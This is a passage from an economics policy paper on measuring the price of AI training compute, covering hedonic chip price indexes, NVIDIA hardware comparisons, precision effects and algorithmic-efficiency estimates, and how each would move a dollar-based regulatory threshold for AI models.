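A developer with a $50 million training run would be exempt under the first two methods and covered under the others.

### Omitted characteristics

The BLS economists' main objection was that a single score leaves out much of what buyers pay for. They compared three Intel chips with almost the same single-core score:

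| Chip | Cores | Single-core score | Multi-core score | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | $999 |

In the single-core regression, a chip with a 10% higher score cost about 30% more. Some of that premium probably paid for the extra cores and memory that tended to come with faster chips. When a new generation scored higher, the regression valued the improvement at the full premium and so estimated a large fall in the quality-adjusted price. With the multi-core score, a chip that scored 10% higher cost only about 17% more.

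The BLS economists also ran all 512 regressions possible with their nine variables. The results ranged from a fall of 45% a year, when the single-core score was the only variable, to a rise of nearly 8%. The average was a fall of 14%.

But adding variables does not always make a regression more accurate. Byrne and colleagues argue that a benchmark measures what users get from a chip, while technical characteristics only describe how the manufacturer achieves it. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped rising after 2004 because of heat, but Intel kept improving performance by other means. A regression that relies on clock speed would miss those gains. The nine-variable regression also oddly associated a better single-core score with a lower price when the other eight variables were held constant.

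That regression explained about 96% of the variation in prices, compared with 65% for the single-core score. The better fit is a reason to distrust the 42% figure, but, as in the BLS test on cloud computing, a close fit does not show that the trend is right. There is a stronger case against the producer price index than for any particular replacement.

### The method the BLS adopted

The BLS compromised by always including PassMark, a benchmark that reflects the performance of multiple cores, in its regression and using cross-validation to choose among technical characteristics such as cores, clock speeds and power. Cross-validation judges the variables by how well they predict held-back prices, as in the cloud computing test. In a trial on data for 2009 to 2017, this method gave a price decline of 10.95% a year. A simpler selection rule gave 10.69%, even though the two methods chose the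 same variables in only 16 of 34 pairs of quarters.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics began using hedonic price estimation for desktop microprocessors with its data for January 2018, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). The first regression used 81 observations, and the explanatory variables selected were the numbers of cores and threads (sequences of instructions that a chip can process at once). It estimated that prices rose 0.71% over the quarter. The standard error was about 6%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 13%. A $100 million threshold tied to this estimate would have risen to $100.7 million, although the data were consistent with anything from $89 million to $113 million.

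This is a time-dummy regression, which the Schultze panel had specifically advised the BLS not to spend resources on. The panel objected that the method holds the value of each characteristic constant, when in products such as computers that value changes quickly. The BLS reduces the problem by combining only two neighbouring quarters and choosing the variables afresh each time, but this means the formula itself can change every three months.

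### Functional form, markups and tuned benchmarks

The shape of the equation can matter as much as the variables in it. In the previous section's invented price list, a straight line and the logarithmic equation both fit the two year-1 prices perfectly, so those prices provide no basis for choosing between them. Under the straight line, chips of speed 4 and 8 would have cost $3.40 and $6.60 in year 1, or $10.00 together. The pair cost $5.60 in year 2, so the price fall is 44%, compared with 38% under the logarithmic equation. A $100 million threshold would therefore become $56 million instead of $62 million.

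Pakes found that the problem was smaller in real data on personal computers. He tried shorter and longer lists of characteristics and two ways of fitting the equation. Individual coefficients were unstable and sometimes changed sign, but the resulting indexes were very similar. He explains that expensive computers tend to be better in every respect, so the index changes little if the equation attributes a price difference to one characteristic rather than another. But an equation that predicts the logarithm of a price needs a correction when the statistician converts the result back into dollars, and leaving it out lowered Pakes's figures by about 20%. A law that called only for "a hedonic index" would leave that correction to the agency.

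Sellers' markups also complicate quality adjustment, because a regression uses prices, which include profit as well as cost. Suppose a plain chip sells for $20,000, and the only manufacturer offering a version with extra memory charges $30,000 for it, although the memory costs $2,000 to make. A year later every chip has the extra memory and sells for $24,000. If the full $10,000 premium counts as quality, the price has fallen by 20%, from $30,000 to $24,000. If the extra memory is valued at its production cost, the starting price is $22,000 and the price has risen by 9%.

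For a threshold based on spending, the 20% fall is the better measure for developers that wanted the memory, since they paid $30,000 for it. A developer that would have settled for the plain chip now pays 20% more. Markups are a bigger problem when someone uses a price index to judge how fast the technology is improving. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) showed that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank while prices fell rapidly, so cheaper production was not the only cause. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel later warned researchers against inferring the pace of technical progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods.

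Benchmarks bring a different risk, because manufacturers can design or configure a chip to do well on a known test. SPEC publishes results that its member organisations submit, which gives them an opportunity to do this. It is unclear how much tuning has affected microprocessor scores. The damage would depend on the regression. If tuning raised every new chip's score by 5% and the coefficients stayed the same, the single-core regression would record a spurious price fall of about 13%. In the first official BLS regression, where cores and threads did most of the work, the error would be less than 1%. Technical characteristics are harder to inflate, so including them gives some protection, even if they measure performance less directly. (Scores for the capabilities of AI models have measurement problems of their own.)

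### Why a legal index needs more than accuracy

The Schultze panel based its call for caution on the "perceived credibility" of hedonic models. Hulten regards this as a new standard in the debate, under which statistics that affect people's money must meet a stricter test than academic research. Researchers usually try different variables and equations until their results look plausible, and other researchers can challenge those results later. A developer that has already started a training run cannot wait for economists to agree before it learns whether the law applies.

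Publishing the data and the equation would let that developer, or a court, repeat the calculation, but some results would still be hard to defend. Pakes argues that a hedonic coefficient can properly be negative, because it mixes costs with markups that depend on competing products. The Schultze panel treated such coefficients as a warning sign. An agency might have to explain to a judge why its formula predicted a lower price for a chip with more memory, and why this did not matter.

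A stable index would let a developer predict the threshold when it plans a training run. The microprocessor method is less suited to law than to statistics in this respect, because its automatic selection can change the variables each quarter and its cross-validation repeatedly splits the data at random. Automatic selection does limit the analysts' discretion. A legal index could keep the same variables for longer and average several quarters to reduce noise.

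A method can become inaccurate if agencies keep it fixed for too long. The BLS's matched-model index for microprocessors went wrong when Intel stopped cutting the prices of its older chips, even though the BLS had not changed its method. Hulten also points out that the older methods are credible partly because they are familiar. He suggests that the debate would look very different if statistical agencies had used hedonics for decades and someone now proposed switching to matched models.

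## A price index for AI chips

Anyone who builds a price index for AI chips has to choose a measure of quality, as economists did for Intel's microprocessors. The choice is harder for AI chips because only a few models are on sale at a time, each generation differs from the last in almost every respect, and the number format used for arithmetic has changed from 16-bit to 8-bit and now 4-bit. Between NVIDIA's H100 and its GB300, which began shipping in 2025, the measured price of computing speed fell by 36% to 79%, depending on the number format.

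### What makes a chip useful for training

The table gives the main specifications of four NVIDIA chips. The GB200 and GB300 are the versions of the B200 and B300 that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. Speeds are for floating-point operations without sparsity.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | None | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
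| 4-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | None | None | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 186 | 279 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 |
| Link to nearby chips, gigabytes per second | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Chips on the fastest network | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |

A chip's peak speed can grow faster than its usefulness for training, which also depends on memory capacity and bandwidth. During training, a chip's memory holds part of the model and the numbers needed to update it. If the model does not fit on one chip, the developer has to spread it over several, and exchanging results between them takes time. When NVIDIA fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GB200s, the whole model fitted on one chip, which eliminated that traffic. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers move between the memory and the arithmetic units, which sit idle while they wait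 for data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the speed of 47 accelerators had doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled only every four years.

The H200 is a later version of the H100 with better memory, an improvement that an index based on peak speed would miss. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* lists the same 8-bit peak for both, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and 43% more bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a large owner's cost at $1.22 an hour for the H200 and $1.17 for the H100. An index based on peak speed would record a switch to the H200 as a 4% price rise. Under the BLS's approach to computer memory, the extra five cents would count as the value of the better memory, and the index would record no price change.

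Power and reliability also affect what a developer gets for its money. A GB200 draws 1,200 watts against the H100's 700, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can hold fewer of them. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, partly because the copper connections inside the rack kept failing. In a test on 2,496 GB200s reported in June 2025, NVIDIA used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack. It advises holding some in reserve so that one failure does not stop a whole rack. A developer that pays for 72 chips and trains on 64 pays 12.5% more per chip-hour of training.

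### Why the unit should be a cluster

A training cluster needs servers, storage, a network and software as well as chips, and their cost does not move in step with the chip's. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 in 2025. Patel and Nishball priced complete systems in August of that year. With storage and networking, a typical hyperscaler paid about $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, or $31,250 per H100, and about $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, or $54,200 per GB200, which is a ratio of 1.7. With power and other running costs included, the ratio was 1.6, so a GB200 had to train at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to save money, compared with 1.4 times if only chip prices were counted.

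(Without storage and networking, the H100 server cost $190,000, or $23,750 per chip. Epoch AI uses $26,000 for the chip alone, so purchase prices are clearly uncertain.)

The index's unit should also account for software. Patel and Nishball trained the same model on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation rose from 34% to 54% in 16-bit format and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. At a constant $1.42 per chip-hour, the cost of 8-bit training fell by 25%. A matched-model index of H100 prices would not have shown this fall. The software improvements lower the price per delivered operation but don't change the number of operations the model needs. A regulator should therefore count them in the price index and not again as algorithmic efficiency.

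Cluster size also affects the price of training. When NVIDIA went from 512 chips to 5,120, training ran 8.5 times as fast instead of ten times, which makes the same run about 18% more expensive.

### The precision problem

SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations alike, however many bits each number uses. Using fewer bits makes an operation cheaper, but by less than the increase in the chip's peak speed would imply. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, but Patel and Nishball measured utilisation of about 43% in 8-bit and 54% in 16-bit when they trained Llama 3 405B. The chip therefore performed about 1.6 times as many operations per second in 8-bit, and each cost 37% less rather than 50% less. On the GB200, peak speed doubles again from 8-bit to 4-bit, but NVIDIA's training ran at most 1.4 times as fast.

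A 4-bit operation may also be worth less. Salvator explains in *NVIDIA Wins Every MLPerf Training v5.1 Benchmark* that lower precision leaves less information in each calculation, so developers must design the training carefully to keep the results accurate. NVIDIA therefore ran the last few steps of its 4-bit test runs in 8-bit format. But 4-bit training does work outside tests. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the company has used its 4-bit format to pretrain a model with 550 billion parameters.

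An index can hold the number format fixed, use the shortest format each chip supports, or weight each operation by its number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI weights by bits. The next table applies all three methods to chip purchase prices in 2025. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $26,000, and its performance figures imply prices of about $37,300 for the GB200 and $42,300 for the GB300.

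| Measure of speed | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Change, H100 to GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars per trillion 16-bit FLOP/s | $26.30 | $14.90 | $16.90 | −36% |
| Dollars per trillion 8-bit FLOP/s | $13.10 | $7.50 | $8.50 | −36% |
| Dollars per trillion bit-operations a second | $1.64 | $0.93 | $0.71 | −57% |
| Dollars per trillion FLOP/s, shortest format | $13.10 | $3.70 | $2.80 | −79% |

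A $100 million threshold would fall to $64 million, $43 million or $21 million, depending on which of these measures it was tied to. The measures can also disagree about whether prices rose or fell. From the GB200 to the GB300, the price of 8-bit speed rises by 13%, while the bit-weighted price falls by 24%, because NVIDIA raised only the 4-bit speed. A developer that still trains in 8-bit format gains nothing from the faster 4-bit speed, although it may benefit from the GB300's larger memory.

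Bit-weighting gives the H100 the same score in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, but it assumes that halving the bits halves an operation's value. If a developer can train an equally good model with the same number of 8-bit operations, each is worth as much as a 16-bit operation, and the bit-weighted index understates the fall in price.

Gains from shorter number formats also have a limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. A regulator who extrapolates the past decade's trend would probably lower a dollar threshold too fast.

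### Three measures on the same chips

Comparing chips on a standard training task avoids the need to guess what a 4-bit operation is worth. The industry consortium MLCommons runs one set of such tests, and its *MLPerf Training* describes the rules. In the main division, each entrant trains the same model on the same data until it reaches a quality target, and the score is the time taken. For Llama 3.1 405B, the target is a log perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of 5.6. Entrants may choose a shorter number format, but it helps them only if the model still reaches the target.

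The comparison below uses runs on 512 chips. In June 2025, NVIDIA reported run times of 269.12 minutes for the H100 and 121.09 minutes for the GB200, both with 8-bit numbers. It later reported that the GB300, with 4-bit numbers, was up to 4.2 times as fast as the H100, which implies about 64 minutes. The hourly costs are SemiAnalysis' figures for a hyperscaler that owns its chips, and *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, also by SemiAnalysis, dates them to July 2026.

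| | H100, 8-bit | GB200, 8-bit | GB300, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's cost per chip-hour | $1.17 | $1.86 | $2.31 |
| Price per 10^18 peak operations | $0.164 | $0.103 | $0.043 |
| Price per 10^18 delivered operations | $0.38 | $0.26 | About $0.17 |
| Price per completed task | $2,687 | $1,922 | About $1,260 |

The H100 figure for delivered operations uses Patel and Nishball's 43% utilisation, and the GB200 figure uses the 1,960 trillion FLOP/s that NVIDIA achieved on this task. The GB300 figure assumes that the GB300 run took as many operations as the GB200 run but finished 1.9 times as fast.

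From the H100 to the GB200, the price falls by 37% per peak operation, 31% per delivered operation and 28% per completed task. The three measures are close because both chips used the same format. From the H100 to the GB300, the price falls by 74%, 55% and 53% respectively. The GB300's 4-bit peak exaggerates the improvement because the chip achieves only about 25% of that peak, while the H100 achieves 43% of its own.

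The GB200 already achieves part of that improvement. NVIDIA also ran the task on GB200s in 4-bit format and finished up to 3.2 times as fast as on the H100, which lowers the cost to about $1,335. Moving from the GB200 to the GB300 saves only another 5%. Using published rental prices, NVIDIA calculates that the GB200 delivers almost twice the H100's performance per dollar, which agrees with the $1,335 figure.

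All these hourly costs date from one month, so they show how much cheaper the newer chips are to use, not how far prices fell over time. An index would also need the change in the H100's own price.

The task is a better measure of quality than peak speed, but it is very small. The H100 run took about 7 × 10^21 operations, roughly one 14,000th of 10^26. A two-hour run loses little time to the breakdowns that interrupt runs lasting months. Meta achieved 41% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 16-bit format, compared with the 54% that Patel and Nishball measured on up to 2,304 chips. Using the higher figure would have understated Meta's price per operation by about a quarter, though newer software explains some of the difference in utilisation.

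The scores are also noisy, by very roughly 5% either way. If the H100 and GB200 results were both off by that much in opposite directions, the true fall in the cost of the task could be as low as 21% or as high as 35%. Sellers also tune their software for the test before submitting results. NVIDIA raised the GB300's delivered speed on another model, DeepSeek-V3, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s in three months of software work. NVIDIA releases the software, so developers get some of that benefit, but a company with its own training code may not get all of it.

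The price per delivered operation also depends on the model, so it means little unless the index specifies which model was used. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only part of its network for each word, which increases traffic between chips. Even at the higher speed, 10^18 delivered operations cost $0.39 for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, slightly more than the $0.38 for Llama on the H100.

The biggest difference is between training a model and running it. At the same July 2026 costs, SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running DeepSeek R1 at $0.59 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200, a fall of 86%. At faster response speeds, the fall reaches 95%. This matters for training because, in reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers for the developer to score. If a developer spends half its budget on generating answers, its costs have fallen much further than those in the Llama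 benchmark. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index of chip performance for running models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by about 33% a year. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66%, equivalent to a price fall of 26% to 40%. The sample covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

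performance per dollar = Σ (bit-weighted peak speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where Σ adds up all the chips in the sample. Spending is in late-2025 dollars, converted with the consumer price index. Without that conversion, the growth rate is 45%, which is the one to use for a threshold written in ordinary dollars.

The improvement was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300. An agency that updated a threshold every year would have left it almost unchanged at first and then nearly halved it.

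Older estimates put the improvement in performance per dollar at about 30% a year, which means prices fall 23% a year. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measured the performance of all of them in 32-bit format. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, found a similar rate. After four years, a $100 million threshold would fall to $35 million at the older rate and $20 million at the newer one.

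The difference need not mean that progress has sped up. The older study counted each GPU once, while the newer estimate weights chips by what buyers spent on them. The treatment of precision may matter even more. The GB300 took 53% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and its score in Epoch AI's index matches its 4-bit speed. Between the first and last quarters of the series, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because growth was slow at first. If the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit speed and no other chip's score changes, annual growth between those quarters falls from 40% to 31%, almost exactly the older study's rate.

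Changes in number format also inflate comparisons over longer periods. Epoch AI reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's P100, released in 2016. This figure appears to compare 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100. With 16-bit numbers on both, the gain would be about half as large.

A matched-model index would show far less change than any of these. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Over the same two years, the price per unit of performance across all purchases fell by 57% after inflation. Epoch AI assigns every other chip a single price for the whole period, so its data would not include any later discounts on them.

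A new generation of chips does not always save much money. In early 2023 the H100 offered 27% more bit-weighted speed per dollar than the A100, but Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, judged the A100 the better value once they counted the full cost of ownership.

### Where the index breaks down

A hedonic regression needs many models with different mixes of characteristics. Epoch AI's hardware database covers over 180 accelerators, but many entries are incomplete, and only 24 chips have both the prices and the sales figures that its index needs. Even fewer are on sale at any one time. From the H100 to the GB200, 8-bit speed, memory, bandwidth and link speed all rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, so a regression could not separate their effects on price. Pakes found with personal computers that this need not spoil the index, as long as the characteristics keep improving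 together. That condition did not hold for the H200, which had more memory than the H100 but the same 8-bit speed.

The benchmarks don't fill the gap. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf, only NVIDIA's chips had results on Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, according to a table in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark*. The tasks also change: MLCommons added two in that round (MLCommons 2026), and an earlier task based on GPT-3 is no longer included. A statistician can chain an old task to a new one only if the same chips have run both.

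Chips without a market price distort the average in another way. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out most of the margin that NVIDIA's customers pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as a GB200. If a tenth of all spending in late 2025 had moved from the GB200 to the v6e, the index would have risen by 18% with no change in prices. Google would save money from such a shift, but a startup cannot buy chips at Google's cost. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and those sales should eventually provide a market price.

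Bundling hides a chip's price even when NVIDIA sells the chip. A GB200 rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and the network between them, all sold at a single price. Dividing that price by 72 is fine for comparing whole racks, but it would mislead a regulator who compared the result with the price of a bare H100, because the result includes the processors and network.

Purchase prices, like posted rents, can mislead during a shortage. Memory makers could not meet demand for AI chips in late 2025, and an index with one price per chip would not reflect the delay. Buyers may also settle for older chips, which lowers average performance per dollar even if every price stays the same. Developers keep chips for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. An index of new purchases therefore changes sooner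 than what developers pay to train on the chips they already have.

To comply with American export rules, NVIDIA gave the H20, its chip for China, much less arithmetic speed than the H100. The H20 offers about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It made up 11% of the spending in Epoch AI's sample in the first quarter of 2025, and leaving it out raises that quarter's average performance per dollar by 9%. An American regulator should probably exclude it, since American developers have no reason to buy it. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because no public index records what the buyers paid. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

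### The data a regulator would have to compel

With so few sellers, a regulator could get most of the price data from a handful of companies. It would need their invoices for complete systems, showing the date, the configuration, the number of chips, and any discount or prepayment. For chips that a company designs for itself, it would need the payments to manufacturing partners and the cost of the design work. Because NVIDIA accounts for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, a published index of chip prices would come close to revealing what NVIDIA charges. The regulator might have to publish only an average over several quarters and let a court or an auditor see the rest.

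Invoices do not show how well the chips work, so developers would also have to report chip-hours, delivered operations, the number format used at each stage, and time lost to failures. They would have to report pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, because new hardware affects the two so differently. The regulator could require results from a standard task run on every major chip, including those that only their designer uses. MLPerf already has a category for internal hardware, but entry is voluntary.

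Checking the developers' reports would be harder than collecting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which data centres keep a register of what their chips do and an inspector re-runs part of the declared work. They think most such methods are years from being ready, partly because two rival states would need a computing facility that both trust. A domestic agency that can demand records and enter a data centre has an easier job, and it would need to check only a sample of runs to estimate an average price.

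## Adjusting for better training methods

Even an exact price per delivered operation leaves out much of the fall in the cost of training a capable model, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. By most estimates, this saves them more each year than cheaper chips do. A regulator has to decide whether a price index should include that saving before measuring it.

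### The price of an input or of an output

Suppose engineers rebuild a power station so that it burns half as much coal for each unit of electricity. The price of coal has not changed, so an index of fuel prices should not change either, and the saving counts as a gain in productivity. But the cost of generating electricity has fallen, so an index of electricity costs should fall. Training compute is like the coal, and a model's capability is like the electricity.

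On the input view, an index of compute prices should follow p, the price per delivered operation, and ignore better training methods. Buyers and sellers set p in a market, so a regulator can observe it at least roughly, but nobody sells algorithmic efficiency by the unit. Developers also differ widely in how much capability they get from an operation, so a single efficiency figure for the industry would be wrong for most of them. And a test like SB 1047's concerned spending on an input, and a developer with better methods still has to spend $100 million on a $100 million run.

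The output view starts from the purpose of the law. If legislators worry about what a model can do, the relevant price is what it costs to make one that can do it, and that cost falls whether chips get cheaper or methods improve. This is the cost of capability, the least spending on compute that reaches a fixed level of capability q at date t:

K(q, t) = p(t) × F(q, t)

Here F(q, t) is the smallest number of operations needed to reach q with the methods available at date t. The AI Act fits this view, since it lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for changing its threshold.

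The choice matters greatly. Suppose p starts at $1 per 10^18 operations and falls by 30% a year, while better methods halve the necessary operations every 8.4 months (a published rate that the next part explains). After two years, p is $0.49 and F is 14% of its starting value.

| | At the start | After two years, input view | After two years, output view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar threshold | $100 million | $49 million | $6.8 million |
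| Operations threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

A developer that spends $20 million on a training run in the second year would be exempt from both thresholds under the input view and covered by both under the output view.

Cheaper chips do not affect the operations threshold in either column, so a regulator who combined p and algorithmic efficiency in a single "price of compute" and applied it to an operations threshold would lower the threshold too far. It is better to keep two series. The price index should follow p alone, consistent with the input view, and the regulator should account for algorithmic efficiency separately wherever a threshold is meant to represent a level of capability, although the efficiency series is much harder to compile.

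### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the same kind of ratio as algorithmic efficiency (A). The most direct way to measure it is to train small models with and without an improvement and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Experiments are expensive at the scale of leading models, so other researchers rely on data from past models. They fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data, and add a term for the date. If later models have a lower loss than their size and data predict, the date term accounts for the difference, which researchers can use the equation to convert into an equivalent amount of compute.

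In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied this method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that every 8.4 months developers needed only half as much compute to get the same performance, though the 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six times a year. Earlier work on image recognition found halving times of nine months and, for 2012 to 2019, 16 months. None of the data extend past 2023, so all of these estimates describe past progress.

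Benchmark scores offer a way to include later models, many of which have no published loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form, their regression is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + 0.79 × log F + date effect + developer effect + error

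Here s is the share of the test a model gets right, and log F is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. Ten times as much compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79. A date effect can therefore be restated as compute:

gain = 10^(date effect / 0.79)

The estimated gain between the first and last of three periods was 7.5-fold, which implies a date effect of about 0.69. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.4-fold a year. On a mathematics test, the same method gave an 11-fold gain, or about 4.4-fold a year.

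Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, then estimates how much of the improvement in leading models came from extra compute and how much from better software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues that puts the gain from better software at about six times a year for modern models.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these annual rates depend on the assumption that a better method multiplies the value of every operation by the same factor, regardless of the run's size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

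The researchers began by removing modern improvements from a small model, one at a time. Most had provided less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together provided a gain of only 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. According to published estimates, improvements left out of the experiments added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, the researchers could therefore account for a gain of less than 100, far below 22,000.

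The rest of the explained gain came from changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

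The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, so the exact extrapolated factors are uncertain. But the experiments directly show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Gains that depend on scale complicate a compute threshold. The compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, so these gains look like steady progress over time even if nobody invents anything, and part of the measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. A startup with a small run also gets less from a new method than a large developer does, so an average gain estimated from the biggest runs overstates how far the startup's costs have fallen. The historical average also comes mostly from two changes that were complete by 2023, which makes it weak evidence about the rate of progress in 2026.

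The regulator also has to choose a reference method. A transformer's gain over an LSTM keeps rising as training runs get larger, but most later improvements over an early transformer amount to a constant factor, so the gain does not grow with run size. Both measurements are valid, and a law that required thresholds to be "adjusted for algorithmic progress" would leave the agency to choose between them.

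### Why published rates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites three studies for its estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A single dataset from Mertens and colleagues yields nearly that whole range, which helps explain how estimates can differ so much.

The rate of 3.4 times a year describes progress that developers shared, at a given amount of compute. Progress can also be measured by finding the smallest model at each date that reaches a fixed score. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. If each fall took the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the annual rates are about 6 and 60 times.

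| Method | Gain per year | 10^26 operations becomes, after two years | Cost at $1 per 10^18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 231 models, 2012–23 | 2.7 | 1.4 × 10^25 | $14 million |
| MMLU-Pro, progress shared by all developers | 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^24 | $8.5 million |
| Smallest model at a fixed score, major developers | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| Smallest model at a fixed score, any developer | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $28,000 |

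The last row would bring university research groups under a law meant for the largest AI companies.

Searching for the smallest model picks out exceptional cases. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. With more small developers in the sample, the search is more likely to find an extreme case, whose efficiency may not carry over to other tasks. Some small models also get their scores through distillation from a larger model. The study estimates compute from a model's own parameters and data, so it leaves out the larger model's compute. If a regulator counted that compute, as Casper and colleagues propose, the apparent gain would shrink.

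The adjustment also depends on how capability is measured. Loss reflects only the main training run, while benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improved quickly after 2023. A regression on historical data can also confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute, because the developers with the most compute tend to adopt the best methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the total progress estimated by Ho and colleagues by about a factor of ten.

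The most relevant result for a law may be that algorithmic progress mattered less for the best models than for smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to their compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods mainly let other developers reach an old level of performance with less compute. A fixed operations threshold becomes vulnerable to that kind of progress after a few years, when the leading models have moved far beyond it.

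Applying one rate to every developer would be a mistake, however. The study estimates that DeepSeek's efficiency was 2.3 times that of small developers and Microsoft's was 60.5 times, so on these estimates Microsoft got 26 times as much as DeepSeek out of the same number of operations. Much of that difference probably reflects the kinds of models the companies chose to build, but it shows how rough an industry average would be.

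### Capability as the measure of quality

The output view depends on a reliable scale of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tests how well such a scale works in a price index. The index covers what companies charge for using their models, not the cost of training them, so it can't be used to correct a training threshold. It is still the best available test of whether a price index can adjust for capability as the computer indexes adjusted for speed and memory.

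Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, largely from archived web pages, and estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The method comes from educational testing:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

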